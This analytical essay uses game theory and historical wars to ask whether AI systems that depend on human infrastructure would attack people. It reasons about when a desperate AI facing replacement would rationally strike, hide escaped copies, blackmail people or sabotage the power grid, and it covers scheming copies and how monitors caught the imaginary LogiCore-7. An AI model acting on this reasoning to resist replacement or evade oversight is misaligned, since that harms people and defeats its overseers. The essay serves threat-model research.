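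Real AI systems wouldn't fail independently, because their makers use similar data, methods and designs. If twenty systems each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is between 1% and 20%, however their failures are related. Perfect correlation gives the lowest chance, but any failure would then involve all twenty systems at once, leaving none to help. Smith is less worried about farm software than about viruses because he expects that another company's AI could repair the software, but that wouldn't work if the other AI had the same flaw.

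### One copy or every copy

The same issue arises among copies of a single model. In *AI might surprise itself by going rogue*, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, says it matters a lot whether one copy of an AI goes rogue or all of them do at once.

Krueger describes three ways in which every copy of an AI might disobey people. The copies could have been scheming, or secretly plotting against people, all along. Or one copy could think about its values for longer than it ever did in testing, decide that they don't require obedience, and share that conclusion with the others. He compares this to a busy person who takes a few weeks off, realises that they are unhappy and quits their job. A new experience could have a similar effect, and if it were a major news event, for example, most copies would learn of it at about the same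 time.

In the last two cases, the AI wouldn't have been hiding anything, because it wouldn't have known it would change. A developer could test it honestly, find that it valued its survival and the people who kept it running, and release it. All of its copies could later stop valuing these things within a few days. But reflection might also make an AI more cautious, and Krueger doesn't estimate how likely any of these changes is.

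He also considers it practically guaranteed that, unless something changes, someone's copy of a superintelligent AI will eventually go rogue because its user told it to, it misunderstood a command or it suddenly snapped. He says this already happens with current AI agents, which aren't capable enough to stop people from unplugging them. He is unhappy with people who find it reassuring that an AI misbehaves only 1% of the time. Even one in a million might not be reassuring. If a company ran a million copies, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of going rogue, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Most copies couldn't do much harm, but the company might not know in advance which ones could.

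Krueger once took part in an exercise in Washington, D.C., where AI experts and former officials played through a scenario in which an AI obviously went rogue. The players had AI servers unplugged worldwide, but doing this properly took a few months. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed afterwards that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and that the players had lost. In a comment on LessWrong, Krueger writes that people can't stop a rogue AI from taking over unless they can find or contain all of its copies.

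The exercise shows what a group of informed people found believable, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. It also doesn't settle what role infrastructure plays. An AI hiding on a few computers still needs electricity, and if it cares about its future, it has a good reason to leave the people at the power plants alone until it can replace them. One escaped copy would therefore be very dangerous in the long run, but to cause a catastrophe soon, it would probably also need an unusual goal, a short time horizon or poor judgment.

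### Well-meaning systems that disagree

Systems that all mean well can also cause disaster if they disagree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that can each cool the Earth by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms, goes ahead, and changes the climate for everybody.

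In this model, each of *N* agents wants to act only if the true value of the action, *V*\*, is positive. None knows *V*\*, so each relies on an estimate equal to *V*\* plus a random error. If *V*\* is negative, *p* is the chance that an agent's error is large enough to make the action look worthwhile. If the errors are independent and *p* is the same for every agent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose that *V*\* is −1 and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then *p* is about 16%, and the chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty.

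No agent in this model is selfish, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Averaging the estimates would probably give the right answer. But the agent with the highest estimate makes the decision, and the highest estimate tends to rise as the group grows.

The same thing could happen with estimates of *q*, even though these AIs are not well-meaning. Suppose the true chance of surviving alone is 0.05 and each AI's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the simple model, an AI attacks if it thinks *q* is above 0.30, so it would have to overestimate *q* by two and a half standard deviations. The chance of this is about 0.6% for one AI, 12% for at least one of twenty, and 46% for at least one of a hundred. A large enough group will probably contain one that badly overrates its chances, even if the typical AI gets them right.

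The curse is much weaker when an action is obviously terrible. If *V*\* is −3 instead of −1, the chance that any of twenty agents acts falls below 3%. A well-meaning AI is unlikely to conclude by mistake that it should kill most of humanity. It might more easily misjudge a drastic step with large apparent benefits, such as releasing an untested organism to end a famine. In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits, reportedly expecting they "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

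Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position should be less willing to act than their own estimates alone would make them. They could share their information, hold a vote, or act only if the expected benefit is well above zero. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Developers might be able to train AIs to follow a rule like this, perhaps more reliably than people would, but a system that ignored it could still act alone.

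*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly support such caution, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have disagreed. But they add that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones. The record is even less helpful for catastrophes, because people can look back only on the unilateral acts that humanity survived.

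### The weakest link

Economists have a more general model of situations in which one participant can undo everyone else's efforts. Jack Hirshleifer introduced it in 1983 with a story about Anarchia, a round island prone to flooding. *Flooding and weak link game* (2012) retells the story with four inhabitants, who each own part of the land and decide how high to build a dyke there. If one of them builds a low dyke, the whole island floods, however high the other dykes are.

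The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies this to computer systems. Agent *i* puts in effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit and receives *v*ᵢ if the system works. In the weakest-link case, the chance that it works, *P*, depends only on the smallest effort, so each agent tries to maximise

*v*ᵢ*P*(min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

When reliability depends on the lowest effort any agent makes, no agent gains by exceeding that effort. Even in the best stable outcome, reliability therefore depends on the agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. If agents differ in their costs, a larger group tends to be less reliable, because it is more likely to include an agent whose cost of effort is very high. When reliability depends on total effort instead, a larger group tends to be more reliable.

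Varian also finds that the number of agents makes no difference if they are all identical. This is consistent with the result for twenty systems at 1% each, because his agents choose their effort and never fail by chance. Adding AI systems can therefore increase the danger both by creating more opportunities for random failure and by making it more likely that one system has much less reason than the others to keep people alive.

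Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people left the work to others least when the result depended on the lowest contribution, and most when it depended on the highest. People who know that their own failure would ruin things for everyone, including themselves, tend to do their part. This is encouraging, because AI systems that all wanted to keep the power on might behave the same way.

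However, everyone on Anarchia wants to stay dry. An AI that doesn't need to survive, or doesn't care about next year, is more like a landowner who doesn't mind the flood. In Varian's model, that owner's *v*ᵢ is zero, so they build no dyke. The others then stop building too, because their dykes can no longer keep the water out. Similarly, an AI that expects another to bring down the power grid anyway has less to gain by holding back.

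## The case that threats and rivalry make early action rational

An AI with long-term goals and sound judgment might still attack if it had little to gain by waiting. In the simple model, the AI held back because an attack was worth 5 and waiting was worth 30. Now suppose it learns of a 90% chance that its developer will soon replace it with a model that has quite different goals. If replacement would leave it with nothing, the value of waiting, *W*, falls to 0.1 × 30 = 3, and attacking becomes the better choice.

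The AI's chance of surviving alone hasn't changed, and it still expects an attack will probably destroy it. A system in this position is desperate, meaning it expects to lose nearly everything if it waits, so a poor gamble looks better than restraint. Unlike a reckless system, it may have judged the odds correctly.

### How bad the prospects have to be

With these numbers, the AI attacks once the chance of replacement exceeds 83%. That threshold is sensitive to how likely the attack is to work. An attack that worked only half the time would be worth 2.5, and the AI would wait even with a 90% chance of replacement.

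The result also depends on the replacement's goals. Suppose the new model would achieve a fifth of what the old one could have achieved by waiting. *W* is then 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4, and the AI holds back. Any share above about 7% would be enough. A company usually trains its next model with similar data and methods, so some overlap in goals seems likely. But an AI with a strange goal that arose by accident in training might not expect its successor to share it.

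An AI that helped to design its successor could increase the overlap between their goals. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, gives the example of a scheming GPT-8 that passes its objectives on to GPT-9. Ord presents this as a danger, because one misaligned model could compromise a whole line of increasingly powerful ones. But a model that expected to pass on its objectives would have much less reason to risk acting before it was retired.

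A desperate AI may still have reason to wait before attacking. If it knows it has six months left, it could spend five of them preparing. If a month's preparation raised the value of an attack from 5 to 6, and the AI had a 10% chance of being replaced during that month, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is more than the 5 from attacking immediately. An AI that doesn't know when its developer will retire it has more reason to hurry.

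### The "blitz" scenario

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a LessWrong post by otto.barten and Martin (2025), forecasts early attacks. It describes a "blitz" by an AI that is superhuman at some things, such as hacking, and roughly human at long-term planning. The AI attacks from inside the laboratory, or soon after escaping, using whatever weaknesses it can find in existing systems, without first spending years working its way into the economy or the armed forces.

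The post gives three reasons why a misaligned AI might make such a long-shot bet, although some people argue that it never would because it could wait until victory was nearly certain. The AI might expect its developer to shut it down or delete it, it might want something more modest than control of the world, or it might be overconfident or mistaken. Only the first reason, where the AI expects to lose everything anyway, requires neither an error nor an unusual goal.

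In support, otto.barten and Martin quote Toby Ord as saying that a model with only months left may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us". The quote seems to come from an interview with Ord on the 80,000 Hours podcast, but there the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, says the nearly identical words. He introduces the argument as somewhat speculative. If a model's odd values are largely unrelated to those of its successors, he says, it can't wait, because later and stronger models would overpower it.

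Ord agrees with the quotation, though the words aren't his. He says the older argument for patience assumed that an AI could remain the same coherent entity for a long time, whereas a company might release GPT-4.5 and scrap it a few months later. He adds that a system with only a couple of weeks left might attempt something smaller, such as taking over the lab for that time and giving itself a higher reward.

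Wiblin imagines that such an AI might have a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. In the simple model, an attack with those odds is worth 0.01, and the AI prefers it only if the chance of replacement exceeds 99.96%. "Any chance" is too strong for most cases, because an AI would need to be almost certain of losing everything before it attacked at those odds. A model with a fixed retirement date and a successor whose goals it didn't share could be that certain.

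A desperate AI might launch a blitz to create enough chaos to survive and gather resources, perhaps by paying or blackmailing people to build robots. The blitz might include mass cyberattacks on power, finance and communications, sabotage of nuclear reactors, the synthesis of known pathogens, and blackmail. But an AI that crashed the grid would lose its own electricity, and one that released a pandemic might kill the people it meant to blackmail. If it cares about the future, it does better by escaping to other computers, or by threatening people while they keep the power on.

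Dependence on people could influence how a desperate AI attacks even when it doesn't prevent an attack. This is only partly comforting, because an extortionist may have to carry out some of a threat to make people believe it, and an AI that planned to black out one region could black out several. People trying to stop the AI might also shut down systems that everyone relies on.

### Gambling for resurrection

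Leaders who are losing a war face a similar problem. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, model a public that knows less than its leader about whether a war is worth fighting. The public can't judge the decision itself, so it judges the result and removes leaders whose wars go badly. This discourages leaders from starting reckless wars. But a leader whose war is already failing will lose office by stopping, and so may keep fighting when a well-informed public would want peace.

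A developer could create the same problem by replacing any AI that it caught misbehaving. Suppose an AI has secretly copied itself to an outside server and then decides this was a mistake. If confessing means certain replacement, it may do better by hiding the copy and preparing to defend it. The penalty makes a first offence less attractive, but it also makes it harder for an AI that has already offended to stop. Milder treatment for AIs that confess would make stopping easier, but it might also make some AIs more willing to offend in the first place.

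Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a leader can gamble like this even if everyone has the same information. In their model, a leader needs the support of more than half of a group of *n* people. Each member's chance of supporting the leader is *x*, the quality of the war's outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The leader's chance of staying in power is then approximately

Φ(√*n* (*x* − 1/2)),

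where Φ converts a distance from the middle of a bell curve into a probability.

Suppose the group has 200 members and the war is heading for an outcome of 0.4. The leader has about an 8% chance of staying in power. A risky strategy with an equal chance of 0.2 or 0.6 is no better for the country on average, but it raises the leader's chance to about 46%. If the war were heading for 0.6, the leader would have a 92% chance of staying in power, and a gamble between 0.4 and 0.8 would reduce this to about 54%. The leader would therefore gamble only when losing, even without any general taste for risk.

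Goemans and Fey's historical case is Germany in the winter of 1916–17. They argue that by the end of 1916, German leaders were so desperate for an acceptable peace that they were willing to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, even though they knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain knew how dangerous the submarines were, but it wouldn't offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary.

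An AI could be in a similar position if its developer would scrap it for scoring below some standard. If its scores were just short of that standard and a review was coming, it would have a reason to prefer methods that might work very well or fail very badly. Most such gambles would be harmless, such as an unusual approach to a coding problem, but they might do harm if the AI managed a power grid or a biology laboratory. The AI would only have to value staying in use to have this reason, even if it didn't fear death or want power in general.

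### When supplies are about to stop

People could also make an AI desperate by threatening its supplies. The political scientist Dale Copeland's theory of trade and war covers this case. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that dependence on trade makes a state peaceful only while its leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect to lose it, the same dependence gives them a reason to fight, because their country will grow weaker as they wait. Two states that import the same share of their oil could therefore differ in how dangerous they are, depending on whether their leaders expect the imports to continue.

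In 1941, Japan was buying roughly 80% of its oil from the United States. That July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and within weeks the freeze had become an oil embargo. Japan had stockpiled perhaps two years' supply. Its leaders knew that American industry was far larger than theirs, and some of them doubted that they could win a long war. But every month they waited used up fuel that the navy would need if it fought later. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

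Another common explanation, which the political scientist James Fearon mentions in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that Japanese leaders misjudged how willing the United States was to fight a long war in the Pacific. On that view, Japan was closer to a reckless system than a desperate one. It may have been both, since leaders who see no good alternative have a motive to believe that a bad one will work.

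Copeland's theory points to a problem with using dependence to control AI. People can threaten to cut off an AI that relies on them for electricity, and the threat might discourage bad behaviour if the AI believes that good behaviour will keep the power on. But an AI that expects to lose its power whatever it does has no reason to protect the supply. The United States imposed the embargo in response to Japan's expansion, so Japan could perhaps have ended it by withdrawing. By contrast, a company usually retires a model because it has a better one, and the old model can't prevent that by behaving well.

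However, Japan needed oil, which it could seize nearby, while an AI needs work that people do in many different places. Killing those people wouldn't secure the work it was about to lose. The closest equivalent to seizing the oil fields would be taking control of a power plant and forcing its staff to keep working. Japan's example is therefore better evidence that a dependent AI might try to seize control than that it would try to kill everyone.

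### Striking before a rival does

An AI might also act early because a rival AI might be able to disable it without warning, even if its developer had no plan to replace it and its power supply was secure.

Fearon compares this problem to that of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

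Suppose AI systems A and B disagree over how to divide some computing resources. Let *x* be A's share. A wins a conflict with probability *p*₁ if it strikes first and *p*₂ if B does, and conflict costs them *a* and *b*, measured as shares of the resources. A will attack unless *x* is at least *p*₁ − *a*. If B strikes first, it expects to gain 1 − *p*₂ − *b*, so it will attack unless A's share is at most *p*₂ + *b*. No division satisfies both of them if

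*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *a* + *b*.

The left side is the first-strike advantage, the gain in A's chance of winning from acting before B instead of after. Peace fails if this advantage is larger than the two sides' combined costs of conflict. The table uses *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.3, so the advantage is 0.3.

| Situation | Cost to A | Cost to B | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Can peace hold? |
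|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict does little damage | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | No |
| Conflict wrecks infrastructure both need | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 | Yes |
| A no longer needs the infrastructure | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.55 | No |

When conflict does little damage, the two AIs together lose only 0.2, and no division of the resources is safe. Both might still prefer an even split to a fight. Fearon stresses that such bargains always exist, because the two sides can't both strike first. But each would gain by breaking the agreement, so it can't last unless somebody else enforces it.

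If both AIs run on the same power grid and a fight would wreck it, the combined cost rises to 0.5 and any share for A between 0.35 and 0.55 is stable. Shared dependence on human-run infrastructure can therefore keep rival AIs at peace, which also protects the people who live alongside them. But it can prevent only conflicts that would damage the grid. If an AI could delete its rival's copies through a software flaw and leave the power on, the first row of the table would apply again.

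Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to rule out peace by itself. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they didn't conclude that someone was bound to attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. They had already been living at peace with the same weapons. Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes war more likely by leaving fewer acceptable bargains, so that a bluff or a misunderstanding does more harm.

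This history may be less reassuring about AI, because software could change the advantage overnight. An army in 1914 took days or weeks to mobilise, and its neighbours could watch. An AI that discovered a flaw in its rival's security might have a large advantage but little time to use it before someone fixed the flaw.

Fearon also considers weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely and a draw less likely. These can make war less attractive, because a state that cares mostly about survival will avoid the risk of total defeat. An AI that expects defeat if it does nothing would react in the opposite way. Replacement and rivalry could therefore reinforce each other, because an AI in its last month before replacement might accept a fight that it would have avoided when it was new.

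### When one AI can do without people first

Peace between AIs that share a grid depends on both continuing to need it. They probably wouldn't stop needing it at the same time. One might control more robots, or have its own power plants and a larger stock of chips. In the last row of the table, A has become self-sufficient and its cost of conflict has fallen from 0.25 to 0.04. The combined cost is now 0.29, just below the first-strike advantage, so no peaceful division is stable, even though B would lose as much as before.

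A's chance of winning would probably rise as well, because it could attack B's power supply without endangering its own. The attack would also harm the people who ran that supply. A might have nothing against them, but its need for the same grid would no longer protect them.

B could see this coming and attack before A was ready. In Fearon's explanation of such wars, one side is growing stronger and will demand more once it is stronger. It might sincerely prefer to promise restraint and avoid a war, but nobody could hold it to the promise later. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

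For example, suppose the disputed resources are worth 1 in each period, and each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. B has a 60% chance of winning if it fights now, but only 20% from the next period on. If war reduces B's gains by 1, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. A can offer B everything in the current period, which is worth 1. After that, A will be strong enough to leave B only 0.1 per period, which adds 0.9. The best offer B can believe is therefore worth 1.9, which is less than the 5 it expects from fighting, so B attacks.

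If the war would also wreck the grid that B still needs, B might hold back. With these numbers, it attacks only if the damage it would suffer from war is less than 5, half the value of everything in dispute. So dependence can restrain the weaker AI even as it stops restraining the stronger one. B might then look for a way to harm A without damaging the grid, or hurry to become self-sufficient itself, perhaps taking risks with the infrastructure.

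Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that result from broken trust, including wars that start because of a first-strike advantage. The speed at which an AI becomes self-sufficient may therefore matter as much as its doing so before its rivals. Rivals would have time to adjust their agreements if self-sufficiency takes decades, as Timothy B. Lee expects, but they might not if an AI could go from needing millions of workers to needing none within a year or two.

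*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* raises a similar concern about countries. The first to develop superintelligence might outgrow all the others or find a way to disable their nuclear weapons, and they could then do little to punish it for breaking a treaty. Governments could fight over an AI that had no wish to fight anyone, and their war might wreck the same power plants and chip factories.

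A rising power can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up part of its advantage. Fearon points to European states that gained territory and let their neighbours take some too, which gave the neighbours less reason to start a preventive war. An AI close to self-sufficiency could share its robot factories or leave its power plants under someone else's control. It would have to make these concessions while others could still threaten it, because it would have little reason to make them once the threat was gone.

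### Fear of the other side's fear

Two AIs might fight even if neither wanted to strike first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder might shoot because he fears the burglar will, and the burglar might shoot because he realises this. Each person's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid, which Schelling calls the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

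An example with numbers shows why this could be worse among many AIs. Suppose an AI gains 10 from peace and 6 from striking a rival that was holding back. If both strike it gets 3, and if only the rival strikes it gets nothing. Peace is the best outcome, so the AI has no wish to start a fight. But if *r* is the chance that the rival will strike, striking first is better when

6(1 − *r*) + 3*r* > 10(1 − *r*),

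which is true if *r* is above about 57%.

An AI that would wait when facing one rival with a 5% chance of striking would strike first when facing nineteen, because the chance that at least one of them strikes is 62% if they act independently. Each rival can make the same calculation, so the original 5% estimate is too low. This example makes striking look better than it usually would be, because it assumes that one strike deals with all nineteen rivals. An AI might manage that by seizing data centers the rivals share, but otherwise attacking one rival would leave it exposed to the other eighteen.

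Fearon is sceptical of Schelling's argument even with only two sides. If both prefer peace and are only unsure what the other will do, he thinks they should easily be able to talk and settle on peace. He notes that Powell, in earlier work, denied that rational opponents would get caught in such a spiral. AIs that could exchange messages in milliseconds might settle on peace even more easily.

But talking helps only if an AI can believe what it hears, and an AI planning an attack would also say it wanted peace. AIs might do better than people by letting each other inspect their code or memory, but doing so could reveal weaknesses that make a first strike against them easier. With twenty systems, each would also have to reassure nineteen others, and if even one refused inspection, that might be enough to worry the rest.

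### Risks that fall on every system

Rival AIs could endanger the infrastructure without attacking anyone. Suppose twenty AI systems depend on one power grid, and each can plant hidden code in the grid's control software. The code would let an AI threaten to cut off a rival, an advantage worth 5 units. But it would also carry a 2% chance of causing a lasting collapse, in which each of the twenty systems would lose 100 units.

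An AI that plants the code has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is less than the 5 it gains, so it goes ahead. The expected loss to all twenty systems is 40, eight times the gain, not counting the harm to people. If all twenty act and their risks are independent, the chance of a collapse is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Each AI then has an expected loss of 33 against its gain of 5, and all of them would have been better off if none had acted.

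No AI in this example is desperate, and none has misjudged anything. Sharing information can help with the unilateralist's curse, but it wouldn't help here, because the AIs could agree on every number and still act. Each AI also has slightly less reason to hold back once it sees the others go ahead. If the other nineteen have already planted their code, the grid has a 68% chance of surviving what they did, so one more attempt adds only 1.4 percentage points to the risk of collapse, and the last AI's expected loss from acting is 1.4 instead of 2.

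This result depends on rivalry. If a single AI had everything that the twenty systems have at stake, it would compare a gain of 5 with a loss of 40 and leave the grid alone. Infrastructure deterrence can fail for a group of AIs even though each one needs the grid and wants to keep it. Deterrence works better when the acting AI's own loss is large. With these numbers, an AI would hold back if its code had more than a 5% chance of causing a collapse, so it would avoid the worst acts, but moderately dangerous ones would be more likely to accumulate.

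*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a related problem among teams of developers rather than AI systems. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

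If the teams know each other's abilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be without being overtaken. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, and each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing just under 0.3. It would then have almost a 30% chance of a good outcome, whereas losing would give it nothing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the teams were less hostile, and each valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could raise its safety to 0.4.

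More teams, more hostility and, more surprisingly, more information can all increase the danger in this model. Teams that know exactly where they stand can cut safety by just enough to win. AI systems racing to become self-sufficient or to control the same resources could face similar incentives. Only the winner's carelessness matters in the developers' race, but when twenty AIs take risks with one grid, every AI's carelessness matters, including the losers'.

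### Bargains and promises

If an AI attacks because waiting is worth too little, people can try to make waiting worth more. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider AIs that are secretly misaligned but too weak to be confident of taking over. People could offer such an AI something it wants, such as future resources, if it admits its real goals or works honestly in the meantime.

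The offer wouldn't have to be very generous or even very believable. Suppose that people promise an AI a benefit it values at 10 if they replace it. Waiting was worth 3 to the AI, and with a 90% chance of replacement, a fully trusted promise would add 9. The AI would then prefer waiting to an attack worth 5 if it thought there was more than a 22% chance that people would keep their word. If its chance of surviving alone rose to 30%, though, its attack would be worth 30, and people would have to promise a benefit worth at least 30 even if the AI fully trusted them. Early AIs would therefore accept the smallest offers, and they are also the ones most likely to feel pressed for time.

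Trust is the main difficulty. An AI that has accepted retirement in return for a promise can't do anything if its developer breaks that promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that agreements between countries need more than good faith: there must be a large penalty for breaking them. The AI also might not know whether the offer was real, because its developer controls most of what it reads and could invent a deal to test how it responds.

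An AI also has trouble proving what it could do. Fearon describes a similar problem before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan might have gained better terms by showing Russia how strong it was, but explaining its plans would have made them less likely to work. Similarly, an AI that revealed the security flaw it meant to escape through would lose that escape route once someone fixed the flaw. But if people rewarded AIs for merely claiming to be dangerous, harmless ones would have a reason to make the same claim.

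Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people and AIs may each have reason to attack the other first, and that law could change this by making it safe to trade. They propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. Courts would enforce these rights, so an AI would have less need to rely on a developer's goodwill.

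These rights would do little for an AI whose developer could still delete it and keep its money. They would help more if the AI's property could outlast it. An AI that cared only about paperclips could then leave its savings to a fund that made them, so it would no longer lose everything when it was retired. But the law would have to allow this before AIs became desperate, and it would work only for goals that money could advance, which rules out an AI that wanted permanent control of the world.

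A reputation for restraint could also make waiting more valuable. If other AIs stopped trading with any system that planted code in the grid, and the system lost more than 3 as a result, it would no longer gain by planting the code. But the other AIs would have to find out which system was responsible, which might be hard with hidden code, and the grid would have to survive long enough for the penalty to matter. Reputation can also encourage conflict. Fearon notes that states sometimes fight damaging wars to seem tough, so that others won't make demands of them later.

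An AI that is about to disappear gains little from its own reputation, unless it cares how people will treat later models with similar goals. The developer's reputation may be more useful, because the developer will still be there. Each promise a company kept to a retired model would give its next model better evidence that waiting was safe, while a single broken promise could convince every model that learned of it that waiting was less safe.

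## The case that other AI systems would stop the exception

An AI that set out to cause a catastrophe would also threaten every other AI on the same power grid, so the others, whatever their goals, have a selfish reason to protect the people who run the grid. If nineteen out of twenty AIs want the power to stay on, the twentieth has to overcome all of them as well as humanity.

According to this argument, dependence won't restrain every AI, but the AIs it does restrain could stop the rest, which would greatly reduce the danger. If twenty independent systems each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping nine out of ten attempts would cut the chance of at least one catastrophe from 18% to about 2%.

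On Anarchia, one low dyke floods the island because nobody can build on a neighbour's land. If AIs can interfere with each other's plans, the weakest link would no longer decide the outcome, and one capable defender might be enough to protect everyone.

### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that smarter, good AIs would take down badly behaved ones, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. He described this as "my good AI against your bad AI", and he expects the good side to win because he thinks open research lets society progress so quickly that bad actors always trail behind. Shared infrastructure, which LeCun doesn't mention, helps his case because even AIs that aren't good would want to keep the power on.

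LeCun's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans have access to very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. But society survives when a gunman kills dozens of people before the police arrive. If one AI could cause a catastrophe, other AIs would have to stop it before it attacked. They would also need to be capable enough to stop it, and the exception might be the most advanced AI of all.

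Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that another company's AI could repair sabotaged farm software, an argument that depends less on who is ahead. He expects AI to remain "very fragmented", since no company has had anything like a monopoly, even briefly. He allows that the repair would fail if all the AIs colluded, or if the rogue AI locked people out of the machines. His argument also applies only to damage that someone can repair, such as sabotaged tractor software, and not to deaths in a pandemic.

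### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a more careful case for a balance of power. His assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources and AIs of their own could do something equivalent. If unaligned AIs started with 1% of the world's resources, they should then expect to end up with about 1% of the influence. The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy.

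This holds only if people's own AIs are as capable as the unaligned ones and really work for them, and if people care about the long run. Christiano concedes that unaligned AIs might gain a one-time advantage by caring more about the long run, but he doesn't think this changes the basic picture. In a comment on his post, Wei Dai argues that people face a larger handicap, because an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that plans freely, and because people may be unable to copy a strategy they can't understand.

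Even if the assumption is true, an expected share of 1% could mean a 1% chance of controlling everything. Copying an attacker also doesn't help against a first strike that nobody can block, because people would have to know about the attacker before they could copy it.

The argument also assumes that whatever one side loses, the other gains, but in a catastrophe everyone can lose at once. One critic of the assumption illustrates the problem with a game between two equally strong sides, A and B. A has the first chance to press a button, and B has the second. Whoever presses it has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. If neither presses it, each has a 50% chance of winning. B values its own victory at 3 and any other result at 0. A also values its own victory at 3, but it values B's at 2 because it most wants to avoid destruction.

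B will press the button if it gets the chance, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

AIs that need the power grid have a reason to protect people from an AI that doesn't. But they also have a reason to give in to that AI if fighting it might bring down the grid. They would gain nothing by giving in, however, if its goal was the catastrophe itself.

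### Why punishment is not enough

The other AIs might threaten to destroy any system that harmed the people they all rely on. But that threat adds little if an AI isn't already restrained by the prospect of losing its own power supply.

In the simple model, an AI that would achieve most of its goals before the power failed valued an attack at 81 and waiting at 30. The chance that it would survive contributed only 1 of the 81, so the attack would still be worth 80 if other AIs were certain to destroy it afterwards. An AI with a short planning horizon would also ignore the threat if the punishment came after that horizon.

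A threat might work better on a reckless AI, which might believe it could survive without people but not against nineteen hostile rivals. But those rivals would also be losing their electricity, so they would have little time to carry out the threat.

Prevention is different because it takes away what the attacker hopes to gain. If *s* is the chance that the others stop the attack before it achieves anything, the attack is worth (1 − *s*) × 81, and waiting is better once *s* exceeds 63%. For the desperate AI that valued an attack at 5 and waiting at 3, an *s* above 40% is enough. A good defence could therefore discourage even AIs that don't mind dying, provided they knew how good it was.

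To prevent a catastrophe, the other AI systems would have to detect the attack, identify the attacker, have permission to act, be willing to act, and succeed in time. If they had a 90% chance of doing each, they would stop 59% of attempts. The chance of a catastrophe among the twenty systems would fall from 18% to about 8%.

### Detecting the attack and finding its source

The post that describes the "blitz" scenario also describes a case where detection succeeds. LogiCore-7, an imaginary logistics AI, passes its safety tests but secretly seeks more control over its network. It hides copies of itself in other systems, as if to guard against breakdowns, and breaks into the control systems of partner warehouses. A security system detects the extra encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor detects that LogiCore-7 is using more computing power than its job requires. A crisis centre connects the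 two warnings and has the AI isolated before it can do more.

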